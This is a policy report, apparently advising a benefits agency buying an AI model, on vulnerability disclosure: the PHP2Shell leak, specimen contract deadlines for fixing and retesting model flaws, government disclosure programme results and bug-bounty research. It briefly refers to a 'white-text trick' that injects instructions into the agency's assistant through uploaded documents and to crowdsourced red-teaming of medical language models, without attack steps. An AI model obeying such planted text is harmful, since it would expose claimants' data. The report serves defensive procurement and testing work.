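Retraining may bring back a fixed flaw, so the agency should repeat the test for it after every change to the model, its standing instructions or its tools.

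### Publication and the PHP2Shell leak

Once a fix is ready, the supplier and the researcher agree on when to publish. CISA and its partners want suppliers to describe the flaw, its cause, the affected versions and the fix on a page that needs no login. They discourage suppliers from fixing flaws without mentioning them, because customers are then less likely to install the update. For software developed for government use, the guide instead recommends disclosure that is not public.

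Suppliers should also give each flaw in a product a CVE identifier, a public reference number that security tools can look up. This is awkward for rented models because a CVE record is supposed to name the affected versions, and a developer that updates its model without announcing it may not give customers a version to name.

The October 2026 emergency over PHP2Shell shows how publication can go wrong. PHP2Shell is the name for two of the flaws that Calif had turned into working attacks. Under the right conditions, either flaw let an attacker run code on a web server without logging in. According to the PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026), in one of the flaws, a request that reached PHP's memory limit at a particular moment could leave behind half-prepared data, which PHP later treated as valid.

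The Foundation said that consensus decision-making and a shortage of specialists had delayed work on one flaw for months (EconoTimes, *PHP Moves Security Fixes Forward After Vulnerability IDs Leak*, 2026). News of the flaws then leaked a day before the planned announcement (Poireault, *Critical PHP Vulnerabilities Leaked Ahead of Scheduled Security Patch*, 2026). PHP brought its updates forward and released them on 21 October.

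Chainguard, a software supplier, had shipped fixes before the embargo ended. Its chief executive, Dan Lorenc, said reports of attacks justified the decision. Barnes (2026), in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo*, replied that those reports did not hold up and that the decision was wrong. But Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, dated the first attempted attacks to 17 October, four days before the official updates.

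The disagreement matters because releasing a fix also helps attackers, who can compare the old code with the new to work out what was wrong. Chainguard had a reasonable case for protecting its customers early if attacks had already begun, but otherwise its early release increased the danger for everyone still waiting for a fix. A contract should specify who may end an embargo and what evidence they need.

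Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, later asked whether the industry had overreacted. In late October, the security practitioner Adrian Sanabria had seen evidence of attacks on decoy servers but not of breaches. He attributed this partly to luck, because the flaws were very hard to exploit and the public attack code did not seem to work. Fast patching probably helped too, but the absence of breaches doesn't show how much.

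The benefits agency should not expect similar luck, because anyone who learns the white-text trick can paste it into a document. Attackers can also move very fast when a flaw is easy to exploit. In July 2026, they began exploiting a flaw in WordPress, a popular program for running websites, about 90 minutes after its makers released the fix, according to University of Texas RSOC's *Ninety minutes from patch to attack* (2026).

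The agency has one advantage over PHP's users because its assistant runs in one place. The contractor can repair it before publishing anything, and the agency can switch off uploads if news of the flaw leaks. An agency that runs a downloaded model on its own servers is closer to a PHP user, because it has to install each repair itself.

PHP's first repair was also incomplete. *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026) reported that the project patched seven more critical flaws in November, one of them left by the October fix. A few days later, *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path* (Arghire, 2026) described how an attacker could use the same route again by interrupting PHP as it overwrote the data from a user's session. Experts can miss part of a flaw in ordinary code even under this much scrutiny, so an agency has good reason to require a retest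 before it accepts a repair to a model.

### Specimen wording on deadlines

An agency could adapt these terms with its lawyers, using the numbers in square brackets as starting points for negotiation. The 30-day limit matches the penalty-free period suggested for newly reported flaws, and the 90-day limit matches CISA's recommended target for resolving reports. The first protective step has a much shorter deadline because the contractor can usually switch off a feature long before repairing it.

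| Action | Urgent flaw | Any other flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledge the report | [1] business day | [3] business days |
| Tell the Agency | [24] hours | [72] hours |
| Protect users, if necessary by switching off the feature | [24] hours, or [2] hours if the details are public | As agreed with the Agency |
| Try to reproduce the flaw, with at least [60] attempts if it involves a model | [3] business days | [7] business days |
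| Send the report to every Supplier whose product may contribute | [3] business days | [10] business days |
| Complete the repair and pass the retest | [30] days | [90] days |

1. A flaw is "Urgent" if it lets a person see or change someone else's data, if anyone has exploited it to cause harm, or if details that would help an attacker are public. A severity score cannot make an Urgent flaw less urgent.
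2. Each period starts when the Contractor first receives the report, through any channel. If a flaw becomes Urgent later, the shorter periods start then.
3. A model flaw is "Fixed" when [3,000] different attacks that the Contractor has not seen, and [300] repetitions of the original attack, all fail, and ordinary use still works. If one success could expose a person's data, a control outside the model must also prevent the exposure.
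4. The Agency, or a tester it chooses, will carry out the retest within [5] business days of the Contractor reporting a repair. Those days do not count towards the Contractor's deadline. If the retest fails, the original deadline still applies.
5. The Agency may extend a repair deadline in writing while a temporary measure protects users. A Supplier's delay does not extend it automatically.
6. The Contractor will agree a publication date with the person who reported the flaw, normally within [90] days of the report. If the details leak, the Contractor will tell the Agency immediately, and the Agency may end the embargo after consulting the Suppliers working on a repair.
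7. The Agency may switch off any feature itself at any time. The Contractor will provide a control for this that works without the Contractor's help.
8. The Contractor will repeat the test in paragraph 3 before it changes the model, its standing instructions or its tools, or within [2] business days of learning that a Supplier has changed them. If a Fixed flaw returns, the Contractor will treat it as Urgent, and no penalty-free period will apply.

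## What government disclosure programmes have recorded

Public agencies that let outsiders test their systems have received thousands of valid vulnerability reports and have typically recorded about four in five as fixed. None has measured whether its systems ended up with fewer exploitable vulnerabilities than they would have had under closed internal testing. Almost all the evidence concerns ordinary websites and networks. The Defense Department has run crowdsourced tests of AI models, but its published results do not include any fixes.

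| Programme | Period | Reports | Valid | Share valid | Recorded as fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hack the Pentagon (bug bounty) | Spring 2016 | 1,189 | 138 | 12% | 138 |
| Defense Department's permanent VDP | November 2016 to February 2026 | 58,981 | 31,835 | 54% | Over 16,000 by mid-2020 |
| CISA's shared platform | July 2021 to December 2022 | 4,091 | 1,330 | 33% | 1,119 |
| CISA's shared platform | 2023 | 7,058 | 1,094 | 16% | 872 |
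| Defence contractors' pilot | April 2021 to March 2022 | 1,019 | 403 | 40% | 309 |
| Defence contractors' programme | 2025 | 231 | 128 | 55% | 39 or 128 |

The shares are only roughly comparable because Hack the Pentagon and CISA counted reports that were valid and unique, while the permanent Defense Department programme and the contractors' programme count "actionable" ones.

### CISA's shared platform

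CISA opened a shared reporting platform in July 2021 because many agencies had no formal way to receive the reports its directive required them to accept. Researchers submit reports through one website. Bugcrowd, a company that runs disclosure programmes, triages them and forwards the valid ones to the agency concerned. CISA's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy Platform Annual Report 2022* (2023) counted 40 agency programmes on the platform, and The Record reported that there were 51 by the end of 2023.

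The counts for the two periods add up to 11,149 submissions, 2,424 valid flaws and 1,991 fixes. CISA gives a higher total of over 12,000 submissions, perhaps because its earlier figure left out duplicates. On either total, about one submission in five was valid, and agencies fixed 82 percent of the valid flaws. Some of the unfixed flaws were probably still within their deadlines when CISA counted, since agencies took an average of 38 days to fix a flaw in the period to the end of 2022. CISA does not appear to have published later annual totals.

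Triage took much more work as the platform grew. Bugcrowd's staff read about three submissions for every valid flaw up to the end of 2022, and more than six in 2023. CISA paid for triage at first and offered the platform free until February 2025. A small contractor required by a procurement clause to accept reports would have to pay for triage itself or share the cost with others.

CISA also compared agencies before and after they joined the platform. The average agency received three reports in the quarter before joining and 70 in the quarter after, while valid reports rose from one to 16. The Department of Labor said its policy had attracted hardly any researchers until it joined. This is good evidence that a well-known platform brings in testers whom a published VDP alone does not. The size of the increase is less certain because CISA used agencies' own figures as well as the platform's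 records, and an agency with no proper system for reports may have missed some.

In 2023, agencies on the platform received an average of 155 more reports than those outside it, according to Bugcrowd, which has a commercial interest in the result. Larger agencies with more websites may have been more likely to join, which would produce a gap even if the platform had no effect.

CISA said researchers had found flaws on federal systems that the agencies' scanning tools had missed, and that these flaws were in its catalogue of those that attackers are known to use. It did not say how many the researchers found. These cases matter more than the totals, which may include flaws that agencies would have found anyway.

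#### The saving of $4.45 million

CISA estimated that the platform had saved $4.45 million by the end of 2023. It reasoned that the government might have spent that much responding to a full breach if an attacker had exploited just one of the 1,119 repaired flaws. The figure equals the average cost of a data breach in IBM's 2023 study of companies around the world. CISA's report for the previous year used $4.35 million and cited IBM's 2022 average in a footnote.

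The saving therefore rose by $100,000 because IBM's average rose, and it would have been the same however many flaws agencies had fixed. CISA did not estimate how likely anyone was to exploit the flaws, or what a breach of the affected systems would have cost. An agency should not use the figure to justify the price of a disclosure clause.

#### The Hack DHS bounty

The Department of Homeland Security used the platform for a bug bounty called Hack DHS. It invited 726 researchers to test 13 systems, and they found 235 vulnerabilities, 40 of them critical. The department paid $329,900, or about $1,400 per vulnerability. CISA said the researchers had found flaws that traditional testing missed, but again did not say how many. The department set up a separate bounty for the Log4j flaw, a serious weakness in widely used logging software, within 36 hours of the flaw becoming public.

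CISA said few of the reports needed filtering out, which suggests that payment and invitations improved their quality. It also said staff tracked the repair of every flaw within 48 hours "or logged them into a longer-term action planning process". The department may therefore not have fixed every flaw in two days, and any flaw left in a long-term plan is still exploitable.

### Hack the Pentagon and the permanent defence programme

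The Defense Department ran the Hack the Pentagon bounty in 2016 to try out crowdsourced testing on some of its public websites. The first report arrived 13 minutes after the start, according to a department fact sheet. Just over 250 of the 1,410 people who signed up submitted a report. Ash Carter, then defence secretary, said in an account published by the Belfer Center that the department had fixed all 138 valid flaws a little more than a month after the pilot ended.

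The pilot cost $150,000, or about $1,090 per valid flaw, and about half of the money went to the researchers. U.S. Digital Service's *Identifying Security Vulnerabilities in Department of Defense Websites* reports that the department estimated an outside firm would have charged more than $1 million for a comparable assessment. But the department did not hire a firm to test the same websites. A firm with access to the source code might have found flaws that the researchers could not see, and it would have delivered a record of what it had checked. A bounty does not show whether researchers checked a page and found nothing or never looked at it.

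The department followed the pilot with a permanent VDP in November 2016, which pays nothing. In January 2021 it widened the scope from websites to all its publicly accessible systems. The DoD Cyber Crime Center, which runs the programme, counted 58,436 "vulnerabilities" from launch to the end of 2025, 4,456 of them new that year (*2025 Annual Report*). That label is misleading because the count includes reports that gave system owners nothing to fix. Such reports made up 46 percent of the total by February 2026, when 31,835 of 58,981 reports were actionable, according to the Center's *VDP BugBytes* (2026).

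Most of the programme's reports were about faults that the department could correct without a software vendor, such as a badly configured server. *DIB-VDP Feasibility Study* (Yarbrough and Tyzenhaus, 2020), a paper from Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, puts the share at about 80 percent. This helps explain the large number of repairs. It is also a reason to expect a lower repair rate for AI systems, where a prime contractor may need the model developer's help.

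They also examined 400 of the programme's reports and found that researchers first reported a newly published exploit (a working method of attack) an average of 12 days after it was published. Outside researchers therefore look for unknown flaws and also check whether an agency has dealt with known ones. A good internal scanning programme could do much of that checking.

Hack the Pentagon has had less stable support than the VDP. The Cyber Crime Center took it over after the department dissolved the Defense Digital Service, the technology team that had run it. The Center has submitted a funding request for fiscal year 2028, which begins in October 2027. An agency that includes a bounty in a five-year AI contract should decide at the start who will pay for it in the fifth year.

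### The voluntary programme for defence contractors

The Defense Industrial Base Vulnerability Disclosure Program is the closest thing to a test of what contractors would do under a disclosure clause. Outside researchers test contractors' systems and report what they find to the Cyber Crime Center, whose staff check each report, pass it to the company and later verify the repair.

#### The pilot

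Yarbrough and Tyzenhaus proposed a pilot with 20 companies, which they expected to recruit from more than 720 members of a voluntary programme for sharing information about cyberattacks and from about 10,000 companies cleared for classified work. Demand was higher than expected, and 41 companies took part between April 2021 and March 2022. MeriTalk reported that the companies enrolled 348 systems.

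The DoD Cyber Crime Center's *DIB-VDP Pilot 2021 Annual Report* records 288 researchers, 1,019 reports and 403 vulnerabilities. Companies repaired 309, or 77 percent. The other 94 appear to have got no further than a first attempt at repair. Repairs took 55.5 days on average, although the pilot had the same targets as the department's own programme, seven to 60 days.

Some of the findings were serious. In October 2021 a researcher showed that anyone could run commands on a participant's Confluence server, a system for sharing documents within a company. In April 2021 two other systems still had a Cisco flaw listed in the public catalogue under a 2020 number. Both flaws were already known, and an ordinary scan should have caught them. The pilot was probably most valuable to companies with poor internal testing, and it provides less evidence of what outsiders add to good internal testing.

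In the Center's survey of participants, 73 percent said they had benefited greatly from the pilot, 20 percent said they had benefited a little, and 7 percent were neutral. All of them wanted the pilot to continue. The Center did not publish the number of replies. One participant said researchers' tools had put a very heavy load on its systems at first. Such testing could lead to a large bill for a benefits assistant if the model developer charges for each prompt, so the contract should specify who pays.

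Official accounts of the results differ. In a release about its permanent VDP, the DoD Cyber Crime Center said the pilot had found and remediated more than 400 vulnerabilities, but its annual report lists 309 successful repairs. The programme's web page, *DIB-Vulnerability Disclosure Program*, lists 103 reported vulnerabilities, possibly a misprint for 403.

#### Results since 2024

The department launched a permanent version of the contractor programme in April 2024 (Friedman, 2024, *Pentagon formally launches vulnerability disclosure program for defense companies*). The programme is free and voluntary.

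The DoD Cyber Crime Center's *Myte Byte* (2026) recorded eight reports from researchers in April 2026, the latest month with published figures. Five were actionable, and companies completed two repairs. Monthly activity varies considerably. The January issue recorded 23 reports and two repairs, and the February issue recorded 11 reports and no repairs.

Reports to the programme appear to have fallen steeply since the first year. The programme had received 976 reports by the end of 2025, including 231 that year. If the count began with the 2024 launch, researchers sent about 745 in the first eight months or so, around 90 a month. They sent about 19 a month in 2025 and about the same in the first four months of 2026.

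The number of reports may have fallen because researchers found the easy flaws in 2024 and companies fixed them. It may equally have fallen because unpaid researchers lost interest, or because few new companies joined with untested systems. To tell these explanations apart, the Center would need to have the same team test the same systems every year.

The number of repairs is also unclear. The DoD Cyber Crime Center's *Defense Industrial Base Vulnerability Disclosure Program (DIB-VDP)* (2026), an information sheet, lists 128 successful repairs and 29 unsuccessful attempts for 2025. The Center's annual report, published less than three weeks earlier, appears to list 128 actionable reports and 39 successful repairs to date. Depending on which document is correct, the number of repairs was either equal to the number of actionable reports or about 30 percent of it. A contract that requires a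 supplier to publish its results should define "repaired", for example as having passed a retest.

#### Three values for the same repairs

The Center's estimates of the money saved differ even more. Its information sheet gives a "mitigated loss" of $2 million for 2025 and a worst-case figure of $97.7 million, which assumes that attackers would have exploited every flaw once a year. Terry Kalka, who directs the Center's work with defence companies, put the saving at about $1.3 billion in a 2026 presentation, *Securing the Defense Ecosystem*.

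The largest figure is 128 repairs multiplied by $10.22 million, IBM's 2025 average cost of a data breach in the United States. This assumes that every repair prevented a full data breach. But the flaws found in 2025 included seven open redirects, which let an attacker use a trusted web address to send people to another site. An open redirect can help with a phishing attack but seldom exposes a company's files by itself.

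CISA counted the cost of one average breach for all its repairs, which gave $4.45 million, while Kalka counted that cost once for each repair, which gave $1.3 billion. Both figures were calculated rather than measured, so the difference between them does not show which programme works better.

#### Who joins, and who does not

According to PubKGroup's *Defense Completes First Year-Long Contractor Bug-Hunting Session*, 41 small to medium-sized companies took part in the pilot by invitation, out of about 300,000 defence contractors, or about one in 7,000. Today's programme is open to companies that do qualifying defence work. The wider information-sharing scheme it belongs to has more than 1,300 members, which is still a small minority of defence contractors.

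Companies that volunteer to hear about their flaws are probably more willing than others to fix them. If so, a compulsory clause would achieve a lower repair rate than the pilot's 77 percent. If one contractor in ten resembled the volunteers and the others repaired flaws at half the volunteers' rate, a clause that covered everyone would lead to repairs of about 42 percent of reported flaws. The assumption about the other contractors is a guess, since nobody has tested them.

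Self-selection could also make the programme look less useful than a compulsory one would be. Contractors with very poor security who do not want to hear about it may not volunteer, but they have more flaws to find, so each report might prevent more harm. One participant, a small company, said it could not otherwise have afforded such help. A contract clause would cover companies that need help as well as those unwilling to volunteer.

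Companies also chose which systems to enter, and the rules excluded some of the hardest cases. Participants needed the owner's written consent to include a cloud system they did not own, according to the DoD Cyber Crime Center's *DIB-VDP Pilot FAQ*. The pilot did not accept reports about software that companies used as an online service. The benefits assistant's rented model would therefore have been out of scope unless its developer agreed. A company could also accept a risk without fixing it, and the Center would then close the report.

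The programme's confidentiality may matter as much as who joined. The Center promises participants anonymity and describes its approach as "Support, NOT tattle". During the pilot, it did not tell other agencies who was taking part. A contractor that receives the same vulnerability report through its customer may worry about losing the contract or facing a False Claims Act case. That pressure might lead it to fix the flaw faster or to dispute whether the flaw is real. The voluntary programme cannot show which is more likely.

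### The Commerce Department audit

The US Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Department's Vulnerability Reporting and Resolution Program* (20 November 2025) is the best available check on what happens after an agency publishes a VDP. The inspector general's auditors, who are independent of the department's management, tested the systems and repeated the attacks that researchers had reported. The department had published its VDP in March 2021, and a contractor had run the programme since 2022. The programme had accepted 77 reports under a process that began in 2023.

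#### Systems left out

CISA's directive required agencies to cover every internet-accessible system in their disclosure programmes by September 2022. Commerce listed only 64 websites and had not updated the list since 2022. The auditors found another 22 websites that the department owned or operated, so the list omitted about a quarter of the total. They also found more than 500 internet addresses for systems other than websites. Such systems store data and manage the network, and an attacker might use them to get into the department's internal network.

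The auditors then used publicly available tools to attack the systems outside the VDP. They found potential vulnerabilities on 18 of the 22 websites, and exploitable ones on six of the unlisted websites or addresses. Criminals could have tested any of these systems, which researchers who followed the rules would have left alone.

The department said that third parties owned and operated six of the 22 websites. It pointed out that it had used CISA's template, which excludes vendors' systems and tells researchers to contact the vendor. The auditors replied that the department still owned the accounts and data on those services. They had found a password for one of the department's systems on a public third-party site.

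The Commerce Department could not authorise attacks on a company's servers without the company's consent, but it could have asked for that consent. It could also have accepted a report about the password, since a researcher who sees a password on a public page has not broken into anything. An agency that waits until after the purchase to ask its AI supplier for consent could likewise be unable to authorise testing of the supplier's servers.

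#### Restricted tools

The Commerce Department's contractor-run reporting portal banned automated scanners, which many researchers use to look for flaws. Only three of the 24 large agencies that the auditors checked, including Commerce, had such a ban. Department officials did not know about the ban and removed it as soon as the auditors told them.

This kind of ban would do more damage for an AI system, because an attack that works only occasionally takes many attempts to find. The agency should read the rules on its contractor's portal as well as its own policy.

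#### Incomplete fixes

The auditors tried to reproduce the flaws in 71 reports that the department had closed. They confirmed 57 complete repairs but could still reproduce 14 of the flaws (20 percent). Five were exactly where the researcher had reported them, and the other nine were elsewhere on the same website.

The contractor had verified all 14 repairs. It had made a mistake on five, but on the other nine it had checked only the reported location, as its contract required. Staff at the department's most affected bureau had also repaired only the reported location. A contractor that repaired only the benefits assistant's lookup tool would make the same mistake as the bureau's staff.

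These results cast doubt on the repair rates of other programmes. If a fifth of the 1,991 fixes recorded on CISA's platform were incomplete, about 400 of those flaws would still be exploitable. Commerce may be worse than average, but no other programme in the table has published a similar independent retest.

#### Missed deadlines

The US Department of Commerce gave its bureaus 15 days to fix a critical flaw, 30 days for a high-impact flaw and 60 days for a medium-impact one. The bureaus had missed about 35 percent of these deadlines since 2023, including seven out of 25 in 2024.

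Bureaus missed three of five deadlines for critical and high-impact flaws, compared with four of 20 for medium ones. One critical flaw stayed open for 62 days and one medium flaw for 116. Five flaws are too few to give a reliable rate, and the deadlines for more serious flaws are shorter and so harder to meet. Still, there is no sign in these figures that bureaus repaired the urgent flaws first.

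The department's average time to resolve a report rose from 106 days in the first quarter of 2023 to 204 in the second, but had fallen to 25 by the last quarter of 2024. The contractor blamed the earlier delays partly on manual notices and on bureaus' limited access to the reports. Bureaus blamed later delays on separate tracking systems, difficult repairs and a lack of staff and time.

#### Where the chain broke

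Commerce had problems at most stages of vulnerability disclosure, from permitting security testing to fixing vulnerabilities. The table matches each problem to a term an agency could put in an AI contract.

| Problem at Commerce | Link in the chain | Contract term that would help |
|---|---|---|
| 22 websites and over 500 addresses outside the VDP | Permission | The contractor lists every part of the system that people can reach online and updates the list with each release |
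| Ban on automated scanners | Testing | The contractor's permission names automated tools, and its portal may not add restrictions |
| No clear way to report a password on a third-party site | Report | The contractor accepts reports about any system that affects the agency's data, even one that researchers may not test |
| Slow notices and limited access to reports | Handover from triage to remediation | Whoever must make the repair receives the full report by a fixed deadline |
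| Five false confirmations and nine flaws left elsewhere | Remediation | The contractor looks for the same flaw throughout the system, and someone else retests it |
| Seven of 25 repairs late in 2024 | Remediation | Missed deadlines go automatically to a senior manager at the agency |

Triage seems to have worked. The auditors checked a random sample of 50 accepted and rejected reports and listed no problems with how the contractor had sorted them.

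If 80 percent of repairs were complete and 72 percent were on time, and the two were unrelated, only about 58 percent of valid reports led to a complete repair by the deadline. This figure is rough because the auditors tested completeness and timeliness on different sets of reports. The department accepted all three of the audit's recommendations, which were to widen the scope, repair flaws throughout affected systems and automate reminders about late repairs.

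### Crowdsourced tests of AI systems

The Defense Department has also invited crowds to test AI models. Its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office finished a military medicine pilot, run by the non-profit Humane Intelligence, in January 2025, according to Nextgov's *DOD announces completion of pilot to identify medical AI vulnerabilities* (2025). More than 200 people tested three popular language models on summarising doctors' notes and answering questions as a medical advice chatbot.

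The testers produced more than 800 findings of potential vulnerabilities and biases, about four per person. The department's announcement, reposted in OrangeSlices' *CDAO Sponsors Crowdsourced AI Assurance Pilot in the Context of Military Medicine*, called both uses "prospective", so the testers were examining models the department might use, not a deployed system connected to patients' records. They could find a summary that left out an allergy, but they were less likely to find a fault like the one in the benefits assistant's lookup tool, because that kind of fault exists only in the finished product.

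The Defense Department confirmed that each of the 138 flaws from Hack the Pentagon was valid and unique. The 800 AI findings were "potential" and included biases as well as vulnerabilities, so the two totals are not equivalent. At the Hack the Pentagon rate, 800 unsorted reports would contain about 93 valid and unique flaws. The rate for AI could be much higher or lower, and the department has not published it.

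Some of the testers were insiders, including clinicians and healthcare analysts from the Defense Health Agency, the armed services and the military's medical university. This was probably an advantage, because a doctor can recognise a dangerous summary that a security researcher would accept. But their involvement makes the pilot a large, organised red-teaming exercise rather than a standing invitation to anyone who finds a flaw.

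The department's announcement does not describe any fixes, identify the three models, or say whether their developers received the findings. CDO Magazine's *DoD Red-Teaming Pilot Identifies 800 AI Vulnerabilities in LLMs* (2025) reported that the main product was to be a set of benchmarks for evaluating future vendors and tools. Such benchmarks can help an agency choose between suppliers, but they don't help people who already use one of the three models unless its developer learns what went wrong.

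In spring 2024 the office had held an earlier exercise, a bias bounty, which paid people for finding prompts that make a model treat groups unfairly. A fix is harder to define for bias than for a leaked file, because bias often appears only across many answers. For example, if a chatbot recommends a specialist to 60 of 100 fictional male patients and 45 of 100 otherwise identical female patients, no single answer is wrong. To check a fix, the contractor would need to repeat the comparison after changing the model, with enough patients to rule out chance.

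The pilot's published results are evidence that a crowd can find problems in AI models, but not that such a test makes a purchased system safer. They include no record of the valid findings, who received them, what the recipients changed, or how often each problem occurred before and after. An agency that pays for a crowdsourced AI test should therefore require this record.

### What a comparison group would add

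Each of these programmes counted the flaws that people found. Nobody knows how many flaws those people missed, or how many of the reported flaws the agency's own testers would have found a month later. Suppose outsiders report 100 flaws in an agency's systems and the agency fixes 80. If its own testers would have found and fixed 70 of those anyway, outside testing removed ten additional flaws, and if they would have found none, it removed 80. The programme would publish the same figures in either case.

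Breach statistics alone would not show whether disclosure programmes improve security. An agency that opens its systems to outside testing often improves its logging and hires more security staff at the same time, so breaches might fall because of those changes instead. Recorded breaches might even rise, because better logging lets the agency detect attacks it would previously have missed.

The Commerce auditors found potential vulnerabilities on 82 percent of the websites outside the VDP, but did not publish results from the same scans on the 64 websites inside it, so readers cannot compare the two groups. If the listed sites had done much better, that would have been evidence in favour of outside testing, but not proof, because a department may also neglect to update the sites it forgets to list.

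A fairer test would take a group of similar systems and open a random half to outside researchers. Every system would get the same internal testing. After a year, an independent team that did not know which systems had been open would attack them all and count the remaining exploitable vulnerabilities.

The number of systems needed depends on how much difference outside testing makes. If closed systems averaged five remaining exploitable vulnerabilities and open ones averaged half as many, about ten systems in each group would give an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. If open systems averaged four, the same chance of detecting it would take about 70 in each group. These estimates assume that the counts vary only by chance around each average, but real systems differ more than that.

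CISA could have run a similar experiment in 2023, when eleven new agency programmes joined its platform. It could have chosen at random which joined first, then had the same team test early and late joiners before the late ones opened. GSA could do this with AI assistants bought through its contracts by phasing in public testing over a year.

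## Outside testing compared with closed internal testing

Years of reports about web browsers show that outside researchers find flaws that internal teams miss. But nobody has shown that opening a system to outsiders leaves fewer exploitable vulnerabilities than spending the same money on closed internal testing. The evidence favours using both. AI tools now let some internal teams find hundreds of flaws in a month, which may leave fewer for outsiders to find.

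### When a fix prevents an attack

Fixing a flaw prevents an attack only if an attacker would have found it. An outsider's report therefore helps the benefits agency most when a criminal would have found the flaw before the contractor's own testers did. If the testers would have fixed it first, the report only saves time. Atefi, Sivagnanam and colleagues (2023) argue in *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* that a report's value depends on how likely a criminal was to find the flaw first, as well as on how serious the flaw is.

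A report can even do harm, according to Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, a paper presented in 2004. When a software company publishes a fix, attackers learn about the flaw, and many users take months to install the fix. Let *C*pub be the cost of attacks after publication, *C*priv the extra cost if criminals find the flaw first and use it in secret, and *p* the probability that they find it. Disclosure reduces the expected cost of attacks only if:

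*p* × (*C*priv + *C*pub) > *C*pub

Suppose attacks after a flaw is published would cost $100,000 and secret attacks before publication would cost another $300,000. Disclosure then saves money on average only if criminals have more than a 25 percent chance of finding the flaw themselves (100,000 / 400,000). If their chance is 10 percent, disclosure saves money only if the secret attacks would cost more than nine times as much as the later ones.

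The calculation is much more favourable for the benefits assistant, which the contractor can repair before anyone publishes the flaw. *C*pub is then close to zero, and even a small chance of a criminal finding the flaw is a reason to report it. Rescorla acknowledged that private fixes change the result. Both internal testers and outsiders who use coordinated disclosure can provide such fixes. Publication could still cause harm if the weakness is in a rented model and other customers have not yet protected themselves.

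### Whether finding flaws uses them up

Fixing 30 flaws leaves an attacker much less to find if the system has 50, but makes almost no difference if it has 5,000.

Rescorla looked for signs that testers were running out of flaws in four operating systems: Windows NT 4.0, Solaris 2.5.1, FreeBSD 4.0 and Red Hat Linux 7.0. Data from a public vulnerability database showed no clear decline in the rate of discovery for any of them. Rescorla suggested putting somewhat less effort into looking for flaws and more into recovering from attacks, but did not conclude that looking for flaws was useless, because the database was of poor quality.

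*Milk or Wine* (Ozment and Schechter, 2006) used better data and reached a more encouraging result. It studied OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers put security first, and traced each reported flaw through the source code to the version that introduced it. People reported 58 flaws from the original version in the first half of the 7.5-year study and only 28 in the second half. The researchers estimated that about two-thirds of the original flaws had been found by the end. Progress was slow, since finding half of those reported took at least 2.6 years.

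The decline might partly reflect less searching, because Ozment and Schechter could not measure how hard people had looked. But Shi, Zou and colleagues later extended the analysis to 22 years of OpenBSD and nine years of the Firefox browser in *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, and concluded that both had become less vulnerable.

Testing can deplete the flaws in software only if the software stays much the same. At the end of the 2006 study, at least 61 percent of OpenBSD's code was unchanged from the original version. The benefits assistant's lookup tool might last as long, but the contractor could replace the assistant's language model every few months. Testing is therefore more likely to deplete the flaws in the contractor's own code than those in the model.

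Neither Rescorla nor Ozment and Schechter separated flaws found by outsiders from those found by developers, so their results help answer whether finding flaws is worthwhile, but not who should look for them.

### How often two people find the same flaw

Researchers can estimate an attacker's chance of finding a known flaw from how often two people report the same one. In *Taking Stock* (2017), Herr, Schneier and Morris examined more than 2,600 vulnerabilities and found that at least two parties had independently discovered 12.7 percent of them. The rate was 10.8 percent for Chrome, 14 percent for Firefox and 21.9 percent for Android. They cite an earlier study by Ozment that found a rate of just under 8 percent for Microsoft products. Atefi and colleagues found rates of about 9 percent in the released versions of both Firefox and Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome.

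With rates this low, the contractor's testers would probably have missed most of the flaws that outsiders report, so outside testing adds something. But criminals would probably have missed most of them too, so many of the repairs prevent no attack, which weakens the case for a disclosure clause.

The chance that an attacker would find a flaw is probably higher than these figures suggest. Once a company fixes a flaw, nobody can rediscover it, and the browser makers took an average of 74 to 81 days to fix flaws in released versions. A criminal might have years to find a flaw that nobody reports. Bounty programs seldom pay for duplicates, so a researcher who learns that someone else has already reported a flaw may not report it again.

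Herr and colleagues found that more than 60 percent of vulnerability rediscoveries in Chrome and Android came within a month of the first disclosure. If criminals follow a similar pattern, a contractor that takes 90 days to fix a flaw will often be too late.

### What browser bounties added to internal testing

*An Empirical Study of Vulnerability Rewards Programs* (Finifter, Akhawe and Wagner, 2013) examined three years of bounties from Google and Mozilla, which have kept unusually good records of who found each flaw in their browsers. Google paid about $580,000 for 501 bounties on Chrome, or roughly $1,160 each, and Mozilla paid about $570,000 for 190 on Firefox, or roughly $3,000 each. Flaws found through the bounties made up 28 percent of the patched flaws in Chrome's security advisories and 24 percent of those in Firefox's.

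Finifter and colleagues concluded that both programmes compared well on cost with hiring full-time security researchers. This comparison does not show how many of the same flaws those researchers would have found.

Atefi and colleagues came closer to answering this by comparing the flaws that each group reported. They collected 25,358 valid reports for Chromium and 6,066 for Firefox, up to September 2022. The flaws reported by outsiders and internal teams differed significantly in severity, type of weakness and the part of the browser affected. This suggests that outsiders were not merely repeating the internal teams' work.

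The researchers also identified 37 Chromium flaws and 18 Firefox flaws that attackers had used. The flaws outsiders reported resembled these more closely than internally reported flaws did in whether they affected a publicly released version.

| Share of flaws affecting a released version | Chromium | Firefox |
|---|---|---|
| Internal reports | 50% | 46% |
| Outsiders' reports | 79% | 58% |
| Flaws that attackers used | 100% | 89% |

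This is partly to the internal teams' credit, since a flaw they remove before release never puts the public at risk. Outsiders' reports are also an imperfect guide to what attackers will do. For example, relatively few of them concerned the part of Firefox that attackers exploited most often. These comparisons are rough because so few attacks are known.

#### Attempts to show cause and effect

Companies with and without bounties differ in other ways, so comparing them can mislead. Sridhar and Ng (2021) tried to correct for this with instrumental variables, a statistical method for separating causation from correlation. Their results support the view that bounties are cost-effective for companies of all types. Ng worked for HackerOne, which has a commercial interest in the result.

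In July 2024, Google raised the top rewards in its main bounty by up to 200 percent. *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (Wang, Banchio and colleagues, 2025) compared the flaws reported before and after the increase, and also tracked two Google bounties whose rewards had not changed. After the increase, the main programme received about 13 more flaws a month, a rise of 37 percent. High-value flaws increased, but the researchers had no firm evidence that the higher rewards caused the rise in the total.

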